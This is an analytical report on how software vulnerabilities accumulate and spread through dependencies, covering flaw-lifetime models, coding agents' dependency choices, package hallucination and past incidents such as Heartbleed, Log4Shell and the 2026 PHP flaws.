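Vulnerabilities that nobody finds stay in the code while new ones are added, so the stock of flaws depends on how long they last as well as how many are introduced. In large open-source projects, published vulnerabilities have lasted about four years on average, so even one serious flaw per thousand changes can build up to thousands of flaws. Coding agents have been in wide use for less than half that time, so much of any build-up from their code is still to come.

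### The stock-and-flow identity

If as many flaws leave the code each month as enter it, the stock stays constant. In this steady state:

stock of flaws = flaws added per month × mean flaw lifetime in months

The same identity, called Little's law in queueing theory, gives the number of customers in a shop. If 20 people enter per hour and stay for half an hour on average, the shop holds 10 on average.

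If, to use invented figures, AI tools write 100,000 changes a month and one in 1,000 adds a serious flaw, they add 100 serious flaws a month. If those flaws last 48 months on average, the stock tends towards 100 × 48 = 4,800.

Getting there takes years. If people remove flaws in proportion to the stock, about one in 48 each month, then:

stock after t months = eventual stock × (1 − e^(−t / mean lifetime))

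After a year, the tools have added 1,200 flaws and people have removed about 140, leaving a stock of about 1,060. The stock takes more than nine years to reach 90% of its eventual level.

| Invented scenario | Flaws added per month | Mean lifetime | Stock after a year | Eventual stock |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 100 | 48 months | 1,060 | 4,800 |
| Half the flaw rate, three times the changes | 150 | 48 months | 1,590 | 7,200 |
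| Original, but with faster removal | 100 | 12 months | 760 | 1,200 |

In the second scenario, each change is half as likely to introduce a flaw, yet the eventual stock of flaws is 50% larger. In the third, faster removal cuts the eventual stock by 75% but the stock after one year by only 28%, so a project that judged the effort then would underestimate its effect.

These figures don't subtract the flaws people would have added without the tools. Suppose people would have written 60,000 of the 100,000 changes, with the same flaw rate and lifetime. They would have added 60 flaws a month and built up a stock of 2,880, so the tools' net contribution is 1,920. If people's flaw rate had been twice as high, at one in 500, their stock would have been 5,760 and the tools would have reduced the total by 960.

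Flaw lifetimes can differ too. Even if people would otherwise have written all 100,000 changes with the same flaw rate, the tools would add 1,200 flaws to the stock if flaws in AI-written code lasted 60 months instead of 48.

### How long flaws last

*How Long Do Vulnerabilities Live in the Code?* (Alexopoulos, Brack and colleagues, 2022) has the largest set of measured lifetimes. The researchers linked 5,914 CVEs in eleven well-known projects to the commits that fixed them, and estimated for 5,436 of these CVEs how long the flaw had been in the code. The mean was 1,501 days, or 49 months. Project means ranged from 758 days in Chromium, the browser code behind Google Chrome, to 3,169 days in the network tool tcpdump. In Linux, Chromium and Firefox, the three projects tested for this, lifetimes did not differ significantly by type of mistake.

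The lifetimes roughly followed an exponential distribution, as they would if flaws were removed at a rate proportional to the stock. This supports the build-up formula, at least for published vulnerabilities in large, old projects written mainly in C and C++.

A flaw spends most of its life undetected. GitHub's *2020 State of the Octoverse* (2021) estimated that a vulnerability typically went undetected for 218 weeks, and that the community then took 4.4 weeks to release a fix. GitHub warned that the 218-week figure was probably too high because it counted every version that an advisory might cover. *Open Source, Open Threats?* (2025) measured the time from a package's first vulnerable release to its first repaired one, which averaged between 847 and 1,473 days depending on the package ecosystem.

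Estimates of how long flaws last depend heavily on the method. Shi, Zou and colleagues, in *Does OpenBSD and Firefox's Security Improve with Time?*, report a median lifetime of 308 days for Firefox, while Alexopoulos and colleagues report 1,082. Shi and colleagues dated each flaw from the most recent earlier change to any line that its repair touched, and ignored any time before Firefox 4.0 came out in 2011. When Alexopoulos and colleagues tested a similar method on 1,171 CVEs of known origin, it underestimated lifetimes by 347 days on average. Their own method, which averages the dates of several likely commits, overestimated them by 117 days. Since the stock of flaws is proportional to their mean lifetime, a threefold disagreement about lifetimes could lead to an equally large disagreement about the stock.

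All these figures also leave out flaws that nobody has found, whose lifetimes are still running. The resulting bias is worst in young code. Suppose flaws last 48 months on average, and a researcher looks only at those added in one month and repaired within the following year. Their average lifetime would be less than six months, because no flaw that lasted longer than a year could be in the sample. Early lifetime figures for AI-written code will look reassuringly short for the same reason.

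### Newer data from the Linux kernel

Jenny Guanni Qu, a researcher at the venture capital fund Pebblebed, measured how long bugs last in the Linux kernel, using 125,183 records of fixes that each name the commit that introduced the bug. Slashdot's *How Long Does It Take to Fix Linux Kernel Bugs?* gives a mean lifetime of 2.1 years, a median of 0.7 years and a maximum of 20.7 years. Qu calls the records vulnerabilities, but the Linux news site It's FOSS points out that they cover bugs of all kinds. That may be why the bugs had shorter lifetimes than the kernel's CVEs, which lasted 4.7 years on average in the data of Alexopoulos and colleagues. An ordinary bug often makes a program fail in normal use, while a vulnerability may cause no trouble until someone looks for it.

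More kernel bugs disappear early, and more last a very long time, than a single removal rate would produce. With a mean of 2.1 years, an exponential distribution would have a median of about 1.5 years and leave 9% of bugs unfound after five years. The actual median is 0.7 years, and 13.5% are still unfound after five years. The Shape of Code's *Lifetime of coding mistakes in the Linux kernel* (2025) describes a related pattern in 53 kernel versions before their release. Most fixes came in the first few days, and a curve combining a fast and a slow decline fitted the data.

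With such a mixture, the typical flaw is a poor guide to the stock. In a hypothetical case, four fifths of flaws disappear after one month and the rest last 48 months. The mean lifetime is 10.4 months, and the long-lived flaws make up 92% of the stock at any given time.

### How long AI-introduced flaws survive

*Debt Behind the AI Boom* comes closest to measuring how long flaws in AI-written code last. In its survival data, the oldest issues were about as likely as recent ones to still be present. If issues were removed at a constant rate that left 21% after three months, only about 1% would remain after nine. The age groups are not strictly comparable, but a minority of AI-introduced issues also appears to be long-lived.

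The audit also counted surviving AI-introduced issues directly, and the total rose from a few hundred in early 2025 to more than 100,000 by February 2026. The audit doesn't report a separate survival rate for security issues, but if they survived at the average rate, about 5,000 of these were possible security flaws. One of them is a web request without a time limit, which can leave a program waiting forever if the other computer never responds. The coding agent Devin added it to a search tool in December 2024, and it was still there at the time of the audit.

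Flaws might last longer in AI-written code than in human-written code if nobody involved knows the code well. Pebblebed's *Who Writes the Bugs?* reports that kernel bugs fixed by their own author lasted 0.88 years on average, about a third as long as the others. Someone who merges an agent's work without studying it may be slower to find its bugs than an author would be. This is conjecture, and the kernel difference may partly arise because authors notice their most obvious mistakes soon after making them.

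### Whether finding flaws uses up the supply

In the identity, shorter lifetimes mean a smaller stock, but searching shortens lifetimes only if people can find a substantial part of the existing flaws. If the supply is so large that each discovery barely reduces it, maintainers can repair flaws for years without making the next one harder to find. Security researchers have argued about whether searching depletes the supply since at least 2004.

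Rescorla, in *Is finding security holes a good idea?*, tested a standard model from reliability engineering. It takes one release of a program, containing N flaws, and assumes that people find flaws in proportion to the number remaining:

flaws found per month = N × b × e^(−bt)

Here b sets how fast people find flaws and t is the time since release. If the model is right, the rate of discovery should fall as fewer flaws remain. Rescorla looked for such a decline in four operating systems, Windows NT 4.0, Solaris 2.5.1, FreeBSD 4.0 and Red Hat Linux 7.0, and found no statistically significant one. When he grouped the vulnerabilities by the year they were introduced, from 1997 to 2000, only those from 1999 showed a clear decline.

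Rescorla then pooled all 1,391 usable vulnerabilities, which biases the result towards showing depletion because flaws in newer programs had not had time to grow old. The fitted curve implied a mean lifetime of 48.6 months, or a half-life of about 2.8 years. (The paper's text gives the half-life as 2.5 years in one place and about 3.5 in another.) This was an upper limit on the speed of depletion, and Rescorla could not rule out that there was no depletion at all.

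The paper drew a controversial conclusion about publishing flaws. Publication exposes everyone who has not yet installed the repair, so it reduces the expected harm only if attackers were likely enough to find the same flaw themselves. In a nearly endless supply of flaws, that chance is close to zero. But the paper's test was weak. Each of the four programs had only 39 to 111 vulnerabilities, so a real decline could easily have failed to reach statistical significance.

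Two years later, Ozment and Schechter, in *Milk or Wine*, challenged the result with better data on one operating system, OpenBSD, whose developers prioritise security. They used its version history to date each flaw. Of the 140 vulnerabilities reported over 7.5 years, 87 were already in the first version studied. Reports of these original flaws fell from 58 in the first half of the period to 28 in the second. The only model that fitted the data acceptably implied that about 68% of the original flaws had been found by the end.

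That is evidence that the flaws were being depleted, but slowly. Half of the reported original flaws took at least 2.6 years to be found, even in a project known for its security audits. Ozment and Schechter had no measure of how hard people had searched, so some of the fall could be due to people losing interest in old code. They also counted closely related flaws reported together as one, which they say may exaggerate the depletion.

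Later studies have not fully settled the matter. Shi and colleagues extended the OpenBSD data to 2020 and added nine years of Firefox data. Known vulnerabilities per line of code fell over time in both projects, but new code was not consistently safer. Some of the fall may be temporary, because people have had less time to find the flaws in recent releases.

Alexopoulos and colleagues found that the average age of flaws at repair rose by about 43 days per year. They reject the optimistic explanation that projects were adding fewer new flaws and working through a backlog of old ones, because the distribution of flaw lifetimes stayed exponential. Under that explanation, it would have changed shape, with few young flaws left. They also found no evidence that projects were adding significantly fewer flaws than before. In some projects, though, flaws aged more slowly than the code around them,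 which suggests that the oldest code may be slowly maturing.

Differences in effort complicate any such comparison. Neuhaus and Plattner (2012), in *Software Security Economics*, found that in Mozilla and the web server Tomcat, the number of vulnerability fixes rose and fell in proportion to the number of people making them. A falling count may therefore mean that fewer people are working on fixes. Causation could also run the other way, since a project with more flaws may assign more people to fix them.

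AI has now abruptly increased the amount of searching. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 led to fixes for 22 security flaws in Firefox 148, and two versions later an early Claude Mythos Preview led to fixes for 271, according to Mozilla's *The zero-days are numbered*. Firefox's chief technology officer, Bobby Holley, called the defects "finite" and said defenders could "finally find them all", according to The Next Web's *Mozilla patched 271 Firefox bugs found by Anthropic's Mythos*. The jump from 22 to 271 shows that many flaws had survived years of expert attention, but not how many remain, because a search by a stronger model could produce another jump. A series of equally strong searches that found fewer and fewer flaws in the same code would be better evidence that the flaws were running out.

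Overall, the data suggest that the stock of flaws slowly shrinks in code that people leave alone. At the end of the OpenBSD study, at least 61% of the code was unchanged from 7.5 years earlier. In a project where agents add and rewrite code every day, reviewers have no such stable body of code to work through, and the stock of flaws can grow even as they fix old ones.

### Rising volume

The identity assumes a steady inflow, but the inflow is probably growing fast. GitHub counted more than five times as many commits in September 2026 as a year earlier. If the number of new flaws grew fivefold every year and flaws lasted 48 months on average, most flaws at any time would be recent, and the stock would equal only about six and a half months of the current inflow. Multiplying that inflow by 48 would overstate the current stock about sevenfold. If the inflow then stopped growing, the stock would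 still rise for years, towards about seven times its size when growth stopped.

GitHub measured the growth in commits, but nobody has measured the growth in flaws, which may be faster or slower. Ozment and Schechter found no significant correlation between how much code an OpenBSD release changed and how many vulnerabilities it introduced. They compared only eight releases, too few to rule out a fairly strong link.

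Growth can also overwhelm the people who fix flaws. The build-up formula assumes that removals double when flaws double, which requires searching and fixing to keep pace. If a group of projects could remove at most 80 flaws a month while 100 arrived, the stock would grow by 20 a month indefinitely, and flaws would last longer and longer. Neuhaus and Plattner's results are consistent with a limit on removals but don't demonstrate one. AI tools that find and repair flaws could raise such a limit.

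### Flaws that lead to more flaws

The identity also treats the inflow as independent of the stock. Sun and colleagues showed in controlled tests that agents write more vulnerable code when similar code nearby is vulnerable, so existing flaws can produce new ones. If each flaw leads to an average of R copies during its lifetime, and R is less than 1, the textbook result is:

eventual stock = (flaws added independently per month × mean lifetime) / (1 − R)

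If R were 0.2, an invented value, the stock in the example would grow from 4,800 to 6,000. If R were 1 or more, the stock would have no upper limit. Copying has been measured, but R is unknown because Sun and colleagues chose tasks with similar code nearby, and nobody knows how often agents meet that situation in ordinary work. Secure code has the opposite effect, so repairing a flaw could also prevent copies of it.

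A model can also put the same mistake into many projects that share no code. Newer models sometimes repeated the flaws that Deng and colleagues had found in AI-built applications, which is some evidence for this. Any estimate of how often it happens across real projects is conjecture.

When the same mistake appears in many places, the risk changes, because an attacker or defender who learns to recognise one instance could search for the others. Discoveries would then come in bursts, and how long hundreds of flaws last could depend on who noticed the pattern first. The repetition doesn't by itself change the average stock of flaws, because Little's law doesn't require flaws to be independent.

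### Models trained on AI-written code

Developers train language models partly on public code, which now includes code that earlier models wrote. If the model-written code contains more flaws of a certain kind, later models could learn to write those flaws more often, and their output could enter the next training set. Unlike copying within a repository, this would spread a flaw to projects that had never contained it.

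This loop is conjecture. Veracode attributes the models' poor results in Java to old code in their training data, but people wrote that code, and Veracode has not tested the explanation by training models on different data.

The trend in controlled tests gives no sign so far that training on AI-written code makes models produce much more flawed code. AI's visible share of public code has risen sharply since 2025, while average results in Veracode's tests have stayed level or improved. Model developers may have offset any harm by improving their training methods or selecting code more carefully. AI-written code that has passed tests and review could even be better training material than the average human-written file. To separate these effects, researchers would have to train otherwise identical models with and without AI-written code and compare their flaw rates.

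## How a flaw spreads through dependencies and copied code

A latent flaw in a popular package can end up in more than 100,000 others. Most programs that contain such a flaw can't trigger it, so a count of affected packages usually overstates the danger to any one program. But a flaw in a shared component can also expose thousands of programs at once, and no estimate for a single program captures that risk.

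### The routes a flaw can take

In the earlier example, the blogging tool depended directly on the flawed web-server package, and the company's website depended on it transitively. Lockfiles list both direct and transitive dependencies, so a scanner can raise an alert once the flaw has a CVE.

Copied code does not appear in a project's list of dependencies. A programmer may paste a function into her own project, or a package may bundle a whole library, as Python packages often do with compiled C libraries. *Cross-Ecosystem Vulnerability Analysis for Python Applications* (2026) gives the example of igraph, a Python package that bundles the C library libxml2. Another package, scppin, depends on igraph and so inherited a libxml2 flaw, CVE-2025-6021. A tool that reads only lists of Python packages would detect igraph but not libxml2.

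A container image packs a program together with the libraries and operating-system files it needs, so it runs the same way on any machine. Builders usually start from a public base image and add their own program. A flaw in the base image enters every image built on it and stays in each one until someone rebuilds it. New images can spread quickly. *State of DevSecOps*, a report by the monitoring company Datadog, found that 32% of organisations use public images in the common Docker format less than a day after release, and 50% use libraries that new. Datadog adds that a compromised image could do more damage than a compromised library because it has broader access to the system.

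### How concentrated the networks are

In *Small World with High Risks*, Zimmermann, Staicu and colleagues (2019) mapped the dependencies among all 676,539 packages on npm in April 2018. The average package had only 2.8 direct dependencies but about 80 in total. The five packages with the widest reach each had between 134,774 and 166,086 others depending on them, directly or transitively, or roughly a fifth to a quarter of the registry. The averages are rougher than these maximums. The study reports that the average package had 230 others depending on it, but this figure should equal the average total number of dependencies, about 80, because both count the same pairs of packages.

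By one estimate, up to 40% of npm packages relied on code with a known vulnerability that had no fix. That may be too high, because the estimate mapped dependencies by package name and not by version, so it could count a package that used a safe version. *Original Sin of npm* (Robinson, Ikram and colleagues, 2026) tracked specific versions in a sample of 1.08 million packages and found that 21.6% had a dependency with a known vulnerability. The lower figure is not evidence of improvement, because the methods differed.

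The best-known count for Java concerns Log4Shell, a flaw in the Log4j logging library. Google (2021) first found that 35,863 packages in Maven Central, the main Java registry, had at least one version that depended on the affected code. That was more than 8% of the registry. Google later reduced the count to about 17,000, or 4%, because only one of the two Log4j components it had included contained the flaw. Even 4% is unusually high, since the average Maven advisory affects 2% of packages and the median one less than 0.1%.

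In the first count, only about 7,000 packages had a version that used Log4j directly. For more than 80% of the affected packages, the flawed code was more than one level down the dependency chain, most often five levels and sometimes nine. Their maintainers may not have known that they used Log4j.

Other Maven studies also find that most flaws come through dependencies. In *The Ripple Effect of Vulnerabilities in Maven Central* (2025), 1% of about 4.1 million releases had a known vulnerability of their own, and another 46.8% had one only in their dependencies. *Decoding Dependency Risks* (2025) put the share at 62.89%, counting only the latest release of each package and following dependencies down three levels. The share evidently depends on which releases and advisories researchers include, and neither figure measures how many packages could trigger the flaw.

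### Why fixes travel more slowly than flaws

A latent flaw has years to spread because people install the flawed version during ordinary updates and have no reason to avoid it. When a fix is released, none of the affected programs have it yet, and it has to reach all of them.

Version rules determine how much of this happens automatically. If the blogging tool accepts an open range of versions, a fresh installation of the website can pick up the repaired 2.4.1. If it requires exactly 2.4.0, the tool's maintainers have to publish a new release first. npm developers commonly use open ranges, while Java developers commonly name one version, which Maven uses unless another appears earlier in the dependency graph. Google gives this as a reason fixes spread more slowly in Maven.

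When packages request exact versions, the delays add up. Suppose a flaw is five levels down and the maintainers at each level take 30 days to adopt the release below theirs. The fix then takes 150 days to reach the top. *Out of Sight, Still at Risk* (2025) found that flaws deeper in the tree lasted longer in Maven, even though the delay at each level was stable. The company that builds the website could avoid the wait by requesting version 2.4.1 itself, but only if it knows that its website depends on the package.

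Some vulnerable packages are never fixed. Within a week of Log4Shell's disclosure, maintainers had fixed about 13% of the packages in Google's first count, which Google called a massive effort. Among packages affected by earlier critical vulnerabilities, only 48% had ever been fixed. An abandoned package that requires a flawed version of a dependency blocks the fix unless its users override the version or replace the package. ITPro's *Surging third-party risks create software vulnerability headaches for developer teams* reports Datadog's finding that 42% of services rely on libraries that nobody actively maintains.

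Compatibility is another obstacle. TechRadar's *Businesses are struggling to address vulnerabilities hidden in phantom dependencies* describes an analysis by the security company Endor Labs in which 24% of 1,250 updates to a safe version required a new major version. Such a version can break existing code, which programmers then have to change and retest before they can use the update.

Robinson and colleagues found that 83% of npm vulnerabilities had a fix before they became public, by a median of 19 days. They conclude that slow adoption of fixes, not slow publication, is a main cause of long exposure. Their own data show mainly that the fixes existed, and their evidence for slow adoption comes partly from earlier studies. Data from companies' applications also suggest that fixes are adopted slowly. Cyentia Institute's *2026 State of Software Security* (2026), produced with Veracode, reports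 that companies take 358 days to clear half of the known flaws in third-party components, compared with 243 days for flaws of all kinds.

Flaws are hardest to find and fix in copied code. When libxml2's developers fix a flaw in their library, igraph's users stay exposed until igraph's maintainers replace the bundled copy and publish a new release. If someone has pasted a single function into a private project and renamed its variables, the original developers can't notify them, and a scanner that checks package names and versions won't recognise the code.

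### A program with 200 components

Suppose, to use invented inputs, that a program has 200 components and each has a 1% chance of containing a serious latent flaw. If flaws occur independently, the chance of at least one is:

1 − 0.99^200 = 87%

Now suppose that the program can trigger one flaw in ten. Each component then has a 0.1% chance of containing a reachable flaw, and the chance of at least one is:

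1 − 0.999^200 = 18%

The program almost certainly contains a serious flaw, but probably not one that an attacker could reach. Both results depend heavily on the 1% chance per component. If that chance were 0.1%, the program would have an 18% chance of containing a serious flaw and a 2% chance of containing one that an attacker could reach.

The calculation also assumes that components are flawed independently of one another, but they often come from the same maintainers or contain copies of the same code. Suppose the 200 components form 40 groups of five, and a flaw is always in all five members of a group or in none. The chance of at least one flaw falls from 87% to 33%, because only the 40 groups are independent. The average number of flawed components is still two, so a program with any flaw has six flawed components on average, rather than 2.3. Assuming independence would therefore overstate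 how many programs are flawed and understate how many flawed components each of those programs has.

### When many programs share the same components

The effect on the worst case is much larger across programs. The table compares two groups of 1,000 programs, one in which the programs share no components and one in which they all use the same 200, with the same 1% chance per component.

| | No shared components | Same 200 components |
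|---|---|---|
| Different components in use | 200,000 | 200 |
| Flawed components, on average | 2,000 | 2 |
| Programs with at least one flaw, on average | 866 | 866 |
| Likely outcome | close to 866 programs | all 1,000 (87% chance) or none (13%) |
| Programs that one flaw affects | 1 | 1,000 |

Sharing components doesn't change the chance that an individual program has a flaw, which is 87% either way, but it replaces many flaws that each affect one program with a few that each affect many. Even if only one program in ten can trigger a given flaw, a flaw in a common component leaves about 100 programs open to the same attack on the same day. Without sharing, an attacker would have to find a different flaw for each program.

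Sharing also makes repair much less work, because maintainers have to fix two components instead of 2,000, and each fix protects everyone who installs it. The slow spread of fixes matters so much because it reduces this benefit.

Real programs fall somewhere between the two columns, and the npm data show strong clustering. Robinson and colleagues counted 2.15 million cases of a known vulnerability in a package's dependencies, an average of two per package in the sample. If those cases were scattered at random, about 86% of packages would have at least one. Only 21.6% did, and those packages averaged about nine each. The cases cluster partly because some packages have hundreds of dependencies and others have none, and partly because many packages use the same flawed components. Half of all cases came from 23 CVEs, one of which affected 24,882 packages.

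### How many flaws a program can reach

Counts of vulnerable dependencies can be alarming. Help Net Security's *Open-source security debt grows across commercial software* reports that codebases audited by the company Black Duck had an average of 581 known vulnerabilities, up from 280 a year earlier. Developers surveyed for *Understanding npm Developers' Practices, Challenges, and Recommendations for Secure Package Development* (2026) said their main complaint about security tools was noisy alerts.

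Reachability analysis is the main way to refine such counts. It builds a call graph, a map of which functions call which others, from a program's own code down through its dependencies. Researchers identify the function that contains the flaw, often from what the repair changed, and check whether any chain of calls leads to it. For the company's website, they would look for a chain from the site's code through the blogging tool to the function that returns files.

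*On the Effect of Transitivity and Granularity on Vulnerability Propagation* (Mir, Keshani and Proksch, 2023) examined about 3 million package versions on Maven. About 40% had a known vulnerability somewhere in their dependencies, but only 1.2% of those had a chain of calls to the flawed code. Ranking flaws by number of dependents was also misleading. A flawed version of netty-codec-http, a networking component, was among the dependencies of 142,177 package versions, but only 90 of them had a chain of calls to the flaw. A third as many depended on a flawed version of the XML library dom4j, but 1,438 of them had such a chain.

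Pu, Ying and Gu (2026), in *From Noise to Signal*, traced 27 CVEs through all of npm, more than 34 million package versions. They found no path to the flawed code in 68% of the cases that a search by package would report. When they looked more closely at six major CVEs, they found that 22.8% of the packages that listed the flawed package as a direct dependency never loaded any of its code. The spread of reachable flaws also faded within a few levels of dependency, so the very long chains in dependency counts seldom carry one.

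*A Reality Check on SBOM-based Vulnerability Management* (2025) applied a simpler check to 12 popular projects written in Go. The table's last column shows how each study's share would change the 18% in the 200-component example.

| Study | What it counted | Reachable | Chance of a reachable flaw in the example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mir and colleagues | Maven package versions with a flawed dependency | 1.2% | 2% |
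| *Cross-Ecosystem Vulnerability Analysis for Python Applications* | 3,831 Python packages that require a version with a flawed bundled library | 8% | 15% |
| *A Reality Check on SBOM-based Vulnerability Management* | 121 vulnerabilities that scanners reported in Go projects | 26% | 40% |
| Pu and colleagues | Cases of 27 CVEs across npm | 32% | 47% |

The one in ten used in the example is therefore a reasonable middle value, but the range is wide. The studies count different things, so the last column gives only a rough idea of how much the choice matters. npm packages also tend to be small, so a program that loads one may be more likely to use the flawed part than a program that loads a large Java library and ignores many of its functions.

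Call graphs can understate or overstate the risk. JavaScript programs can decide which function to call while they run, and an analysis that misses such a call to flawed code will wrongly count the program as unaffected. A reachable flaw can also be harmless. *SCARVA* (2026) describes flawed code from the compression library Brotli in the database MongoDB. The code is reachable, but MongoDB's default configuration never selects it. An attacker also has to get harmful input to the flawed function, and none of the four studies tested whether that was possible.

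All four studies cover known flaws, and the reachable share of latent ones could differ. For example, if people mostly find flaws in code that many programs use, the undiscovered ones would be less reachable. A company also can't check in advance whether its software reaches a latent flaw, because nobody yet knows which function contains it. Even after disclosure, the check is often hard to automate because most advisories don't name the flawed function in a form that software can read. The Go vulnerability database is an exception.

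### Which versions AI tools choose

Coding agents now make many of the choices that shape this network. *Towards a Benchmark for Dependency Decision-Making* (Singla, Çakar and colleagues, 2026) examined 117,062 dependency changes in pull requests from agents and people, and checked each new version against the vulnerabilities that were public at the time.

| | Agents | People |
|---|---|---|
| Added or updated dependencies with a known vulnerability | 2.46% | 1.64% |
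| Of those, a safe version was available | 87% | 83% |
| Of those, the repair needs a new major version | 37% | 13% |
| Changes that removed a vulnerability, minus those that added one | −98 | +1,316 |

AI agents chose vulnerable dependency versions one and a half times as often as people did, and the versions they chose were harder to fix. One likely reason is that models reproduce old versions from their training data, and old versions are more often a major release behind.

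The last row is weaker evidence against agents because the pull requests did not involve the same tasks. Those from people changed almost ten dependencies each, compared with fewer than two for agents. Some of the pull requests from people may have been large clean-up jobs, which remove many old vulnerabilities at once. The agents' pull requests are also the ones Kraishan scanned, and they date from July 2025 or earlier.

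*YUL* (Sharma, Reyes and Monperrus, 2026) tested newer models on 60 tasks, running each task three times. Each task was based on a very popular package but didn't name it. In the runs where the agent used that package, Claude Opus 5.5 chose an outdated version 29% of the time and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash 39% of the time.

Much of this came from GitHub Actions, a service that runs automatic jobs such as tests. It has no command that looks up the latest version of a shared step, and both agents chose an outdated one in all 30 runs. Without those runs, the rates fall to 10% for Opus and 22% for DeepSeek. On npm and PyPI, Python's main registry, neither agent chose an outdated version, mostly because they used installation commands that fetch the latest one. The problem therefore depends on the agent's tools at least as much as on what the model learned in training.

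Sharma and colleagues measured only the age of versions, and an outdated version isn't necessarily vulnerable. Some old versions were deliberate choices for compatibility. An older release can also avoid a new latent flaw, as version 2.3.1 of the web-server package did. People also let dependencies fall behind, and ITPro reports that the median dependency in Datadog's data is 278 days behind the latest major version.

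### Packages that do not exist

A model sometimes recommends a package that doesn't exist. Installing it usually fails, but if someone later publishes harmful code under that name, anyone who follows the same recommendation will install it.

*The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains* (Churilov, 2026) tested five recent models and found that 3.6% to 5.0% of the packages they mentioned did not exist. A 2024 study with the same prompts found averages of 5.2% for commercial models and 21.7% for open ones. The one open model in Churilov's test was no worse than the others, but in *Evaluating Inference-Time Defenses Against Package Hallucination in LLM-Generated Code* (2026), the worst small open model invented 63.1% of the Rust packages it recommended.

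Six months later, about 1% of the invented package names in Churilov's test had been registered, at least one of them with malware. These rates probably overstate the problem for coding agents, because the models answered without access to a registry. An agent that tries to install a missing package gets an error and can correct itself.

### New code in place of a library

An agent can also avoid a dependency by writing the function itself. In tests by Sharma and colleagues, Opus finished 34 of 180 runs without declaring any dependency, and DeepSeek did so in 40. The effect was strongest on npm, where Opus used the expected package in only 9 of 30 runs. Many popular npm packages contain only a few lines of code, so an agent can easily replace them with its own code or with functions built into the language.

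This doesn't establish that AI tools are shrinking the dependency network. The test had no human baseline, and in the pull requests that Singla and colleagues studied, agents added about three dependencies for every two they removed.

Replacing a small package with new code can make a program safer. *Detecting and Characterizing Low and No Functionality Packages in the NPM Ecosystem* (2025) classed 17.92% of npm packages as trivial and found that they had about as many vulnerabilities as larger ones. Replacing a trivial package also removes the transitive dependencies it brought in, but no other project tests the new code.

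This moves the 1,000 programs from the column with shared components towards the one without. Each flaw affects fewer programs, but there are more flaws to find, and a repair in one program doesn't help the others. As with copied code, advisories and scanners are unlikely to warn anyone. If a model repeats one mistake in many programs, maintainers have to fix each program separately because there is no common package to repair.

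## What past supply-chain incidents show

Accidental flaws in shared code are the best guide to the damage an AI-written flaw could do, because both spread and come to light in the same way. The five described here were in released software for one to fourteen years before they became public. Attacks that plant harmful code are a poor guide, since they depend on what attackers want rather than how often programmers make mistakes. As of early December 2026, nobody has confirmed that an AI-written flaw caused a serious failure of a shared component.

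### Accidental flaws from 2014 to 2025

| Flaw | Where it was | Released | Made public | Time hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heartbleed | OpenSSL, an encryption library | March 2012 | April 2014 | 2 years |
| Log4Shell | Log4j, a Java logging library | September 2013 | December 2021 | 8 years |
| React2Shell | React, a library for web pages | December 2024 | December 2025 | 1 year |
| PHP2Shell | PHP, a programming language | 2012 | October 2026 | 14 years |
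| Java4Shell | OpenJDK, which runs Java programs | January 2023 or earlier | November 2026 | at least 3 years 10 months |

OpenSSL encrypts much of the traffic between websites and their visitors. At the end of 2011, its reviewer accepted a contributed feature that lacked a length check. The mistake, later named Heartbleed, let outsiders read parts of a server's memory, which could hold passwords and encryption keys. A Google researcher and the Finnish company Codenomicon found it independently. *The Matter of Heartbleed* (Durumeric et al., 2014) estimates that 24% to 55% of popular encrypted sites were initially vulnerable. Most soon installed the fix, but only about a tenth of the vulnerable sites replaced their certificates within a month, although the matching keys might have leaked.

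The often-quoted $500 million cost of Heartbleed, a bug in OpenSSL, was a journalist's rough guess. A better-documented loss is the theft of about 900 people's social insurance numbers from Canada's tax agency. Before Heartbleed, OpenSSL received about $2,000 a year in donations. Afterward, technology companies pledged several million dollars to OpenSSL and similar projects through the Linux Foundation.

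Log4Shell was a design mistake. In 2013 a contributor gave Log4j a feature for fetching information from other computers, and nobody foresaw that outsiders could use it to run their own code on a server. The feature worked as its author intended, so ordinary tests would have passed. An engineer at Alibaba reported the vulnerability in November 2021.

The US Cyber Safety Review Board, a panel of officials and industry experts, concluded in *Review of the December 2021 Log4j Event* (2022) that a security review in 2013 could have caught the flaw, but the volunteers who ran the project lacked the resources for one. One federal department spent 33,000 hours on its response, about sixteen years of full-time work for one person. Attackers seemed to use the flaw less than many experts had feared, though the Board found no authoritative count of attacks. The Board expected vulnerable copies to remain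 in use for a decade or longer, which is plausible given that Google found most of them deep in the dependency chain. Log4j's maintainers had to publish three further releases in December 2021 because the first repair was incomplete.

The React2Shell flaw was in a newer part of React that runs on the server, and it let outsiders run code there without logging in. The researcher Lachlan Davidson reported it on 29 November 2025, and the React team published a repair four days later. Within hours, Amazon saw groups linked to China trying to exploit it. Several days after the repair, the non-profit Shadowserver Foundation still found about 165,000 internet addresses with vulnerable code. Cloudflare, which carries traffic for many websites, hurriedly changed its filters to protect customers from the flaw and caused a 25-minute outage that affected 28% of the web traffic it handles. Researchers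 studying the same part of React soon found other, less serious flaws.

### The PHP flaws of October 2026

PHP runs roughly 70% of websites. On 21 October 2026 the project released emergency fixes for two memory errors, nicknamed PHP2Shell, that could let an outsider run code on a server. Tolmo's *We can now find flaws faster than anyone can fix them*, written by an engineer who had audited the code two years earlier, reports that every version since 2012 had both errors.

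That 2024 audit had reported two problems in the same part of PHP and classed one of them as a crash. Greig (2026), in *PHP says AI review of critical bugs first sparked alarm in August*, quotes the PHP Foundation, a non-profit that funds work on the language, on why the repair was delayed. The security team couldn't agree on a fix because the options risked breaking existing software or creating new problems, and nobody knew how to use the flaw to run code. Work stalled and restarted over months. The time a flaw stays hidden can therefore include a long period when its maintainers know about the bug but not how dangerous it is.

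The security company Calif reported both flaws on 11 August 2026, and repairing them became the Foundation's top priority. OpenAI, Wiz and Trail of Bits also found them in their own audits. This is evidence against Rescorla's suggestion that two people rarely find the same flaw, at least in code that many teams are searching with similar tools.

The plan to publish everything at once then failed. Calif mistakenly posted a video of its attacks, and the PHP Foundation moved the release forward by a day. The Foundation also accuses Chainguard, a company that distributes ready-made software images, of publishing the fix early. Chainguard did not respond to Greig's request for comment. According to *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches* (Arghire, 2026), the first attack attempts came on 17 October, four days before the fixes. The Foundation dates the social media rumours to about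 two days after those attempts, so somebody had probably found the flaws independently or heard about them in private.

Greig reports that VirusTotal found 5.1 million internet addresses running PHP, at least 758,000 of them on versions that no longer receive patches. These figures measure PHP use and don't confirm that any particular server was vulnerable. The security group Cisco Talos estimated that about half of the vulnerable systems might never be patched.

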